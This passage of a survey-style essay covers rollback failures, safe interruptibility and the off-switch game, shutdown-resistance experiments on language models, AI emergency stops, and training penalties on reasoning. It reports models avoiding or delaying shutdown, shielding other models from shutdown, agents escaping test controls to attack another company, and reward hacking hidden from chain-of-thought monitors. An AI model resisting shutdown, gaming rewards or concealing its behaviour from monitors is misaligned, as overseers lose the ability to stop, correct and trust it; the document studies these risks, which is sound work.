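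The diagnosis behind a rollback can be wrong too. *Backstitch* (2026) describes how an engineer rolled back a release in June 2026 because response times seemed to have risen by about 300%. The release included a new measuring library that counted its own periodic calls as customers' requests. The mistake apparently did little harm, because the old version still worked.

### Testing the way back

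Knight did take one standard precaution by installing the new code on a few servers at a time. A staged release limits the damage from a bad version and gives engineers time to notice it. But the staged release ended before the programme began, so the partly updated fleet presumably received no live flagged orders during those five days. The lack of trouble was therefore no evidence of how the servers would handle such orders on the sixth.

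AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, by Sandeep Pokkunuri, describes a test that covers this gap. Engineers send realistic traffic to a group of test servers, update about half of them, then the rest, and finally roll them all back in the same gradual way. If the traffic had included flagged orders, the first stage would have started Power Peg on every server that still had the old code, and the final stage would have shown that rolling back was dangerous.

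Pokkunuri also recommends splitting risky changes into two phases. In the first, engineers update every server to handle a new kind of data, but no server produces it yet. They confirm that the change has reached every server, and usually wait a few days, before they start producing the new data. Knight could have deleted Power Peg from all eight servers, checked them, and then started using the flag.

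A two-phase rollout would not have made every rollback safe. Engineers can undo the second phase alone, but once the new data is in use, they cannot safely return to the version from before the first phase. Knight's staff did something very similar when they removed the code that handled the flag's new meaning while orders carrying that flag were still arriving.

*Miscomputation in software* suggests the simpler remedy of adding a new kind of message instead of reusing the flag. Nothing would then have triggered Power Peg, whichever version each server ran. This design would have ruled out this particular reversal, though not others. The old code might still have rejected or mishandled a message it did not recognise.

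Running mixed versions has caused failures in other systems too. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examined 123 failures that occurred only during upgrades, in eight widely used systems. About two-thirds happened because two versions interacted incompatibly, and 63% surfaced only after release. Ordinary tests miss these failures because they run one version at a time. When the researchers ran existing tests across two versions, they found 20 failures that nobody had reported.

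Their sample does not show how often rollbacks go wrong, because they searched for reports containing "upgrade". They note that users who solved a problem by returning to the old version may never have reported it. They also mention another corrective action that backfired in 2012. Microsoft's Azure cloud service went down on 29 February because of a leap-day bug, and the update meant to fix it was incompatible with a network component and caused a further outage lasting three hours.

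### Cutting off the orders

Knight could have limited its loss without finding the cause. The SEC criticised the firm for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Whether one server was faulty or eight, such a control would have blocked further child orders for the 500-share customer soon after the router had bought 500 shares.

A limit on the firm's total exposure would have been cruder but still effective. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares ended up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the final positions of $6.65 billion had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. Even at a hundredth of that pace, an automatic cut-off would have acted within about 80 seconds.

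A cut-off that blocks all outgoing orders prevents a firm from acquiring more unwanted shares, whatever software its servers run. This works only if the cut-off is outside the servers that staff are trying to repair, for the same reason that a CANDU reactor's emergency rods are separate from its control system. Even then, Knight would still have held whatever it had already bought, and its customers' other orders would have had to wait.

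That cost may have made staff reluctant to disconnect the router, which carried at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to do so. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group. In its announcement of the $12 million penalty, the SEC (2013) also faulted Knight for reacting too narrowly to earlier incidents. In one, a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from test data. Knight then changed the controls on that system but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

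### From fixed code to AI models

Power Peg was ordinary code that did the same thing every time. An engineer could have read it and predicted what the flag would do, but no one can predict a trained model's behavior in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists Knight among six older failures and acknowledges that none of the systems "inferred or generated anything". It still calls the governance failure identical in structure to that of an AI agent acting on corrupted information. The comparison is fair about the missing independent check, but it leaves out how much harder the AI agent's failure would be to diagnose.

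The best-documented rollback of an AI model went well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the previous version over about 24 hours, partly to avoid causing new problems. It reported no reversal. The restored version had been serving the same users only days earlier, whereas Power Peg had been out of use for nine years.

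Willison (2025) quotes an Anthropic notice that new software for running its models had degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours that August. Anthropic rolled back the software for that model, which helped, but only then discovered that Claude Opus 4.0 had the same fault.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes another fault from the same weeks. Engineers had removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying bug. The removal exposed a deeper bug, which sometimes made the model discard the most likely next piece of text. Knight's fault came from leaving old code in place rather than removing it, but in both cases engineers were mistaken about what the old code was still doing.

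Rollback is also less reliable when operating conditions have changed. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested it on AI components for embodied agents, such as robots, after an upgrade had gone live. By then, conditions had changed because of sensor noise, slower actuators or unfamiliar situations. About 80% of the rollbacks succeeded, but the agents' performance recovered only partly, as would be expected if the old version had to use the same noisy sensors.

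## Interrupting and shutting down a learning agent

Knight's staff could have stopped Power Peg by disconnecting a server, because the program behaved the same whether or not anyone was about to disconnect it. But earlier interruptions may have changed a learning agent's behaviour, and if the agent can plan, it may also act in anticipation of the next one. Each use of a stop can therefore change how well it works the next time.

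### How interruptions bias learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners still value the outdoor work more.

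Orseau and Armstrong propose keeping interruptions out of the task that the agent learns. When an operator presses the button, a fixed rule temporarily chooses the agent's actions, as if the agent had chosen them itself. The agent's own rule for choosing actions, its policy, should then become as good as if nobody had ever interrupted it.

The formal definition uses θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect once something has triggered it. Let V(π) be the total future reward that policy π can expect, with later rewards counting for less, and let π* be the best policy for the uninterrupted task. A policy π is safely interruptible if, for every trigger and every takeover rule, some sequence of θ that approaches 1 makes the gap

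V(π*) − V(π)

shrink to zero over time. Both values start from the situations that the interrupted agent has actually reached, but assume that nobody will interrupt it again. A weaker version of the definition requires only the average gap to shrink to zero.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. After an action earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, each method moves its estimate towards a target:

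Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q available in s′)

Sarsa: r + γ · (the Q of the action the agent actually takes in s′)

Here γ is the weight given to later rewards. If an interruption forces a bad action in s′, Sarsa's target includes the value of that action, but Q-learning's does not.

Orseau and Armstrong show the effect with two states. In the first, action A gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state, while action B gives 0.9 and keeps the agent in the first. In the second state, A again gives 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take B, which gives 0. Let γ be 0.5, and let both actions in the second state lead back to the first so that the sums are exact. The methods then converge to these values for the first state.

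| Chance of interruption in the second state | Q-learning: A | Q-learning: B | Sarsa: A | Sarsa: B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| Nearly 1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.45 | 1.80 |

Q-learning prefers A whatever the chance of interruption, which is correct for the uninterrupted task. Sarsa switches to B once that chance exceeds 0.3, and then stays where nobody can interrupt it. If a supervisor could reach the agent only in the second state, the Sarsa agent would have learned to avoid supervision.

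A small change to Sarsa fixes this problem. In the version that Orseau and Armstrong call Safe Sarsa, the update target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption has forced the agent to take a different action.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem for Q-learning holds under these conditions:

- The number of states and actions is finite, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
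- The next state depends only on the current state and action, as do the trigger and the takeover rule.
- Rewards are bounded, and the steps by which the agent adjusts its estimates shrink at a suitable rate.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions, while its own policy comes to choose the best-looking action.
- θ approaches 1.

The first condition excludes irreversible accidents, which are the main reason for having an emergency stop. The fourth limits how fast θ can rise, because an agent can never explore a state in which operators always interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the schedule θ = 1 − c/√n is sufficient, where n is the number of visits to a state. With c = 1, one press in ten would still have no effect after 100 visits. A stop button that deliberately fails this often may be acceptable in a simulator, but hardly where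 a missed stop could cause an irreversible accident.

Like Nussbaum's guarantee, this one also sets no time by which the guaranteed behaviour must appear. It assumes that the designers have specified the reward correctly, so that the agent has nothing to learn about the task from an interruption. If an operator stops a safely interruptible robot because its reward is wrong, the robot will go back to the same behaviour once it is released.

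Orseau and Armstrong proved the weaker property for a much more capable, idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment but that no computer could run. They left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safely interruptible as easily. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models by reinforcement learning.

### The off-switch game

An agent that plans can take being stopped into account even if it has never been stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering an action and aims to maximise the action's value to a human, but is unsure what that value is. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot can learn from the human's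 decision because the human knows the action's value, which *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models as a random draw that only the human sees.

Suppose the robot believes that the action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow only the good action, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot gains 6 by leaving its off switch working. In general, if U is the unknown value and E an average over the robot's beliefs, the gain is

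E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could have either sign.

The robot has no incentive to wait for the human when it is sure of its goal. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, waiting for a human who never makes mistakes is also worth 10, so the robot is indifferent. If the human wrongly stops one good action in twenty, waiting is worth only 9.5, and the robot does better by bypassing the switch. The table shows the same calculation for other degrees of confidence, with the same two possible values and a human who is as likely to stop a good action as to allow a bad one.

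| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate above which bypassing pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But the robot decides whether to bypass the switch based on its own confidence, so a robot that is certain but wrong, the kind people most need to stop, has the same reason to do so as one that is certain and right.

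An agent also tends to become more confident as it learns, so its incentive to defer would shrink during operation, much as the RBMK's operating reactivity margin shrank while xenon built up. Like the reactor's operators, the agent's operators would have no simple way to tell how much was left.

Philosophers disagree about how general the problem is. Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent will prevent anyone from pressing a shutdown button whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if the button is not pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares about what happens afterwards but not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this leaves out the effect of being asked to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that respects human preferences may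 also prefer not to defy them. For example, Thorstad's dog will drop something it wants to eat when asked.

The objection is reasonable, but it depends on the agent caring about people's wishes in the right way, and an operator about to press the button may doubt that it does.

### Giving an AI the goal of being turned off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops an idea, previously raised by others, of giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off and the secondary goal of being useful if it fails at the first. An AI too weak to reach the off switch would do useful work, while one that had become dangerously capable would reach the switch and shut itself down.

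The arrangement uses two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The developers make the outer one as strong as they can and the inner one weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI break out of it. They place the off switch just outside the inner sandbox. For example, a public web page could shut the AI down as soon as it visits, so an AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could immediately achieve its main goal of being shut down. The design resembles a negative void coefficient, because the dangerous increase itself produces the correction.

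One objection is that an AI that wants to be turned off might do harm to make that happen. If it can't reach the switch but knows that people shut down dangerous systems, it has a reason to behave dangerously. Conitzer discusses worse possibilities, such as an AI that shuts itself down by destroying everything around it, or one that first creates other AIs to make sure it stays off. The safety measure would then cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem rules out such behaviour by requiring that the agent not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button.

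Conitzer's answer is to make the safe route to shutdown easier than any harmful one. Developers could also promise to turn the AI off once it has done its work reasonably well. Both answers require them to foresee which routes the AI will find easy. An informal theorem sets out what it would take for the scheme to prevent dangerous AI altogether:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
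2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build a more capable one.
3. That AI breaks out and presses the switch immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. The third fails if training has given the AI other habits, such as finishing every task first. The fourth depends on people, who may be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. People might also come to rely on a system that works for years before it reaches the switch.

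A milder proposal is to train agents to be neutral about how long they run. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which agents collect coins in small grid worlds and learn to choose at random between short and long runs. This removes one motive for resisting shutdown, but it lowers performance, because the agent chooses the short run about as often as the long one even when the long run offers many more coins.

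### Shutdown experiments on language models

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested how thirteen existing models respond to impending shutdown, in more than 100,000 trials. Each model worked through a series of maths problems and, partway through, received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and went on to later problems in 88–95% of trials.

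When the prompt told the models to allow themselves to be shut down, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that this applied even if it interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt said the instruction had priority over any other.

*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that the models were confused about which of two instructions mattered more. The team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 episodes for each wording.

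| What the prompt said about shutdown | Immediate compliance |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |

The first figure looks worse than the earlier results partly because the team counted any delay as a failure, including an attempt to submit answers early. With the clearest wording, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs. All three models complied in every run where the request came after they had finished the maths.

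These results are strong evidence against a robust drive to survive, but weaker evidence that clear instructions solve the problem. A perfect score in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the team does not claim that its wording would work elsewhere. It found that the clarified prompts written by Schlatter and colleagues worked less well than its own.

The two groups also disagree less than it seems, since Schlatter and colleagues name the unfinished task as the cause in their paper's title, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. Critics replied to the DeepMind team that a model reasoning from its task to avoiding shutdown is itself the danger, because almost any task can prompt that reasoning. The practical question is whether developers can anticipate every situation that needs such an instruction. Thorstad adds that the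 test involved no significant harm, so it is weak evidence of how a model would respond if people told it that continuing would be catastrophic.

Prompt wording also mattered in two studies from March 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that researchers at Google DeepMind traced much of the self-protective behaviour in earlier tests to prompts that stressed the importance of the goal, and that the behaviour almost disappeared without that language.

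The other study, led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, used no such language but still found that all seven models tested sometimes protected other models from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other model. When another model was present, the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro resisted its own shutdown also rose from 1% to 31%. Song did not know why. The scenarios were fictional, but the results suggest that clearing up one ambiguity does not remove every cause of resistance.

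### Stop requests in the middle of real work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, built a broader test by inserting stop requests into recorded software work. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of two benchmarks and on 50 recorded sessions of real developers. Each stop request had six wordings and was inserted at ten positions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agent could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from its operator.

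Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. The table shows the Terminal-Bench 2 results and a smaller set of runs without the signature check. The last column covers runs in which the researchers had planted a fake stop request in a file or other data the agent read, so stopping was a mistake.

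| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped on a planted request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

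When the models could not verify stop requests, those that obeyed real requests most reliably were also the easiest for an impostor to stop. Refusing an unsigned request is therefore not always a fault. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the real requests when it could not verify them and none when it could. This is good evidence for building authentication into a stop mechanism instead of relying on wording alone.

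In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to comply came after the agent had checked the signature and found it genuine. The failure rate was also higher for a plain request to stop (2.7%) than for a notice that the task had been cancelled (0.3%). This fits the view that unfinished work drives most of the resistance, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish.

One shutdown message sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect. It said that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, its allowance of text, and must cease all activity. In one case Kimi K3 responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This is a reversal, at least until something else cuts the agent off, because the request to stop made the agent hurry. In the runs without signatures, this message produced the most failures, 21% on one benchmark and 31% on the other.

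The researchers recorded only how each model responded to a request, and they blocked any commands it then tried to run. They did not test whether an agent would try to keep people from sending the request, and an agent that succeeded would get a perfect score.

### Emergency stops in practice

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped the controls of an internal test, and about 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents.

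OpenAI then changed its procedures. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the training run or test unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is sound because uncertainty leads to a stop, but the two periods add up to an hour, which would have been too slow for Knight Capital. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI is aiming for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

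A stop triggered by an alarm depends on the detector catching the problem. In tests that Axios describes, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It never caught half of them, and caught only eight every time. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that instead blocks the credentials an agent needs to act. An operator can use it against a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Like the order cut-off that Knight lacked, it works without the agent's cooperation. However, every important resource must check those credentials, and Axios notes that large AI systems run on many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them.

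A stop can also be too broad. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Perez writes that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. This took a defensive tool away from the cyber-defenders for whom Anthropic had released Mythos 5, though nobody has shown that it increased the risk of attacks. Anthropic restored access in stages after training a filter against the weakness the government had cited.

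### What the law says about a safe stop

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop systems. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The US AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would let federal officials order companies to disable models that could cause catastrophic harm, but Congress has not passed it.

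Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Cutting the power may not meet this requirement. Perez notes that an unnecessary emergency stop can injure riders even on an escalator. An AI agent that loses power while moving a company's records could leave both the old and the new copies incomplete.

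Perez finds that the Act rarely specifies what counts as a safe state, who may order the stop, or what to do if the system resists. The quoted words also describe only the final state, as the American rule on subcritical reactors does.

A safe halt can take time, which is a problem when an agent runs its own shutdown. In one of Biyani and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 verified a request for a scheduled shutdown, then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. A careful employee might do the same, but so might an agent looking for an excuse to continue. Orseau and Armstrong left open the problem of scheduled interruptions, which an agent should prepare for without resisting. Until someone solves it, a separate program could save or undo the unfinished work after the agent has stopped.

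## Training penalties and instructions that increased what they were meant to reduce

Stopping an agent helps only after somebody has noticed a problem, so developers also try to prevent misbehaviour by penalising it in training or forbidding it in a model's instructions. Much of this work concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the one test it can see but fails on other inputs.

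A penalty can fail by making the model hack more, or by leaving less evidence of the same amount of hacking. Suppose a model hacks 100 times and a monitor catches 90 of the hacks. After a penalty, the monitor catches only 40. The monitor would report the same count whether the model now hacks 50 times, which would mean the penalty worked, or still hacks 100 times, which would mean undetected hacks rose from 10 to 60.

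### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers check this text for signs of hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up a shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

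Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

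The last two figures are shares, so the number of unmentioned hacks depends on how the total changed. The table shows several possible changes from a starting total of 100 hacks.

| Assumed change in total hacks | Mentioned at the end | Unmentioned at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of training, for comparison | 89 | 11 |
| Up 26% | 80 | 46 |
| No change | 64 | 36 |
| Down 46% | 34 | 20 |
| Down 69% | 20 | 11 |

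Unmentioned hacks therefore increased unless the total number of hacks fell by more than about 69%. The change in the solutions suggests that the total rose. If it rose in proportion to those features, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled and openly mentioned ones fell by only a tenth.

The 61% is a fall in the count of terms, and a model can mention a hack in fewer words, so it is not evidence that the model hacked less. If openly admitted hacks had fallen by 61%, that would imply that total hacking dropped by almost half (the fourth row).

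Google also examined a comparable run after it had stopped exposing the reasoning to this pressure, and hack-related language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made hacking less visible in the reasoning, but it does not settle whether the penalty also caused the 26% rise in hacking, because hacking often increases during training without any penalty. The run was also small and not part of any production model.

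Lost visibility is still a drawback, because an alarm that relies on written reasoning has less to detect. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Less hacking, but less to see

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found the same problem in 2025. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarises their result as showing that penalising suspicious reasoning can suppress the visible evidence faster than it suppresses the behaviour itself.

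*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares training with and without such pressure, which helps separate the two effects. Models rewarded only for the task learned to hack. When the researchers also rewarded them for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning, hacking rose more slowly, but the models still learned it, and the monitor became less accurate in all three test environments.

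The extra reward reduced hacking, at least for a while, compared with what would have happened without it. Whether it reduced undetected hacking depends on how much accuracy the monitor lost. Suppose that without the extra reward, a model would have hacked on 60% of tasks and the monitor would have caught 80% of those hacks, leaving undetected hacks on 12% of tasks. If the extra reward cuts hacking by a third, to 40% of tasks, but the monitor now catches only half of those hacks, undetected hacking rises by two-thirds, to 20% of tasks.

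Reasoning can become less informative even when training doesn't directly reward or penalize it. This happened under the task reward alone in two of the three environments. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on faulty rewards. The best score a monitor achieved for identifying hacking from the reasoning was 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. Better monitors can't recover much from reasoning that contains little information. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised the paper's two scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average.

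The information-theory experiments also included a reward scheme that apparently reduced hacking itself. Hacking disappeared or never emerged in two environments and was substantially lower in the third. Training pressure can therefore reduce hacking as intended, but the monitor's score is not a reliable measure of whether it has. In Zhou and Tao's experiments, models from runs with the same median monitor score of zero hacked in 9% to 94% of their answers, depending on the run. Zhou and Tao found this difference by running the models' code on tests that were not used in the reward.

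### Asking for the fault during training

Small reward hacks matter partly because learning them can lead a model to hack where the harm is serious. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training a model to hack on tasks where this did minor harm raised its rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where it did serious harm. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably made the hacking more likely to generalise.

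If developers tell a model in training not to hack but the grader still rewards hacks, each rewarded hack may also teach the model to ignore the instruction. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) instead added a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and left it out when they tested the model. For example, they asked for code that would pass the test provided but fail on most other inputs, then trained the model on such code.

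They compared this with ordinary training followed by a safety instruction at test time, in four settings.

| Model and task | Unwanted lesson in the training data | Result of requesting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2 7B, programming | Passing only the visible test | Two of four requests left the model better than before training, although every example was a hack |
| Llama 3 8B, rating restaurant reviews | Giving higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance | The best request recovered most of the lost accuracy |
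| Gemma 2B, arithmetic | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Most requests that asserted the user was right reduced the agreement |
| Qwen 2 7B, replies to online posts | Insulting the other person | Four of five requests lowered harassment compared with the safety instruction |

The improvement in the first row probably came from other lessons in the same examples, such as correct Python syntax.

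Wichers and colleagues propose that if training prompts ask a model to misbehave, the model doesn't have to learn to misbehave unasked. A simplified calculation shows why this could work. Suppose the model chooses between a hack and a proper solution, and p is its probability of choosing the hack under a given prompt before a training step. If the training example is a hack, a standard step raises the log-odds of hacking in proportion to 1 − p. Under a neutral prompt with p = 0.02, that factor is 0.98. If a request for hacks raises p to 0.9, the factor is only 0.1, so the model learns much less from the example.

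If this account is right, the requests that best elicit the behaviour before training should also protect best against it. Wichers and colleagues found this in four of five cases, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, Qwen 2 had not yet learned to follow instructions, so none of the requests made it hack before training, but inoculation still worked. This account therefore can't be the whole explanation. Training still had to teach Qwen 2 to hack, and may have taught it to do so only when the request was present.

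The method is also sensitive to wording. In the arithmetic task, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Most requests to praise the user reduced the praise but left the model's agreement with wrong answers unchanged or increased it. A developer who asked for the wrong part of the behaviour could therefore make the harmful part worse.

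Inoculation has also worked outside these small experiments. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model that reward hacking was acceptable during reinforcement learning on a production setup. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour that otherwise followed from learning to hack.

### When the request becomes a trigger

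Dubiński and colleagues then tested what happens if the training request, or something like it, reappears later. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions in an unusual format, whose answers were individually harmless but matched Hitler's biography. The inoculating instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The researchers then asked each model its name in the same format, and asked separate open-ended questions to look for broader misalignment, such as harmful advice.

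| Training and test instruction | Gave its name as Hitler | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not inoculated, no instruction | 31% | 11% |
| Inoculated, no instruction | At most 1% in seven of ten models | 6% |
| Inoculated, training instruction repeated | Nearly 100% | 13% |

The instruction that suppressed the behaviour in most models also reliably brought it back. If the instruction appears in a share f of such conversations, a successfully inoculated model adopts the persona in about that share, which is less often than the untreated model does as long as f is below 31%. For the misaligned answers, the break-even point is about 71%. Both figures assume that the instruction has no effect on an untreated model.

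An instruction with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. This is a reversal in the strict sense, because an operator who added the instruction as a precaution would have caused the behaviour it forbids. Models without inoculation showed no consistent response to such instructions, so the effect came from the inoculation training.

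The results vary too much to support a general rate. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some inoculated models never adopted the persona and others adopted it up to 90% of the time. With a different inoculating instruction, the persona disappeared in every run and returned only when the test instruction was very close to the original.

The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for them. When another model had written the answers, repeating the instruction later produced misaligned answers to the open-ended questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and neither a harmless variant of the instruction nor an opposite one produced any misaligned answers. Training on written reasoning also reduced the problem. Anthropic's reinforcement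 learning probably trained its models on their own answers and written reasoning, so they may be less prone to this problem than the models in the persona experiment.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculating phrase as a learned trigger and tests a possible fix. The method collects the model's normal answers without the phrase, then trains the model to give the same answers when the phrase is present.

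### An instruction whose effect changed with language

In the persona experiment, the direction of an instruction's effect depended on earlier training. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) argues that it can also depend on the conversation's language. The paper reports 1,584 simulations, each with ten agents running on the same model. An authority figure subjected the agents to growing coercion, including sexual pressure, over 15 turns in an imagined residential facility. Some agents received an extra instruction to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people.

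The first study used 150 runs of Llama 3.3 70B, half in English and half in Japanese. Fukui gave the instruction to 0, 2, 5, 8 or all 10 agents and measured a "collective pathology index":

z(private thoughts) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

Each term is based on the share of utterances that contain certain keywords or marks, and z is the number of standard deviations that share is above or below the average. Private thoughts are passages in brackets or between asterisks.

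The table compares runs in which all the agents had the instruction with runs in which none did. It gives Hedges' g, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A negative value means the instruction lowered the index. The results for the second and third models come from a later study of 80 runs.

| Model | English | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- |
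| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | −0.62 | −0.14 |

The reversal appears only in Llama, with a 95% confidence interval from +0.06 to +1.92. The other two models' Japanese results do not differ significantly from zero. But these models are a weak test, because the instruction did not increase protective speech by the required 20% in either model or language. Protective vocabulary fell by about a quarter in GPT-4o-mini's Japanese runs. Fukui acknowledges that the instruction may not have influenced these models.

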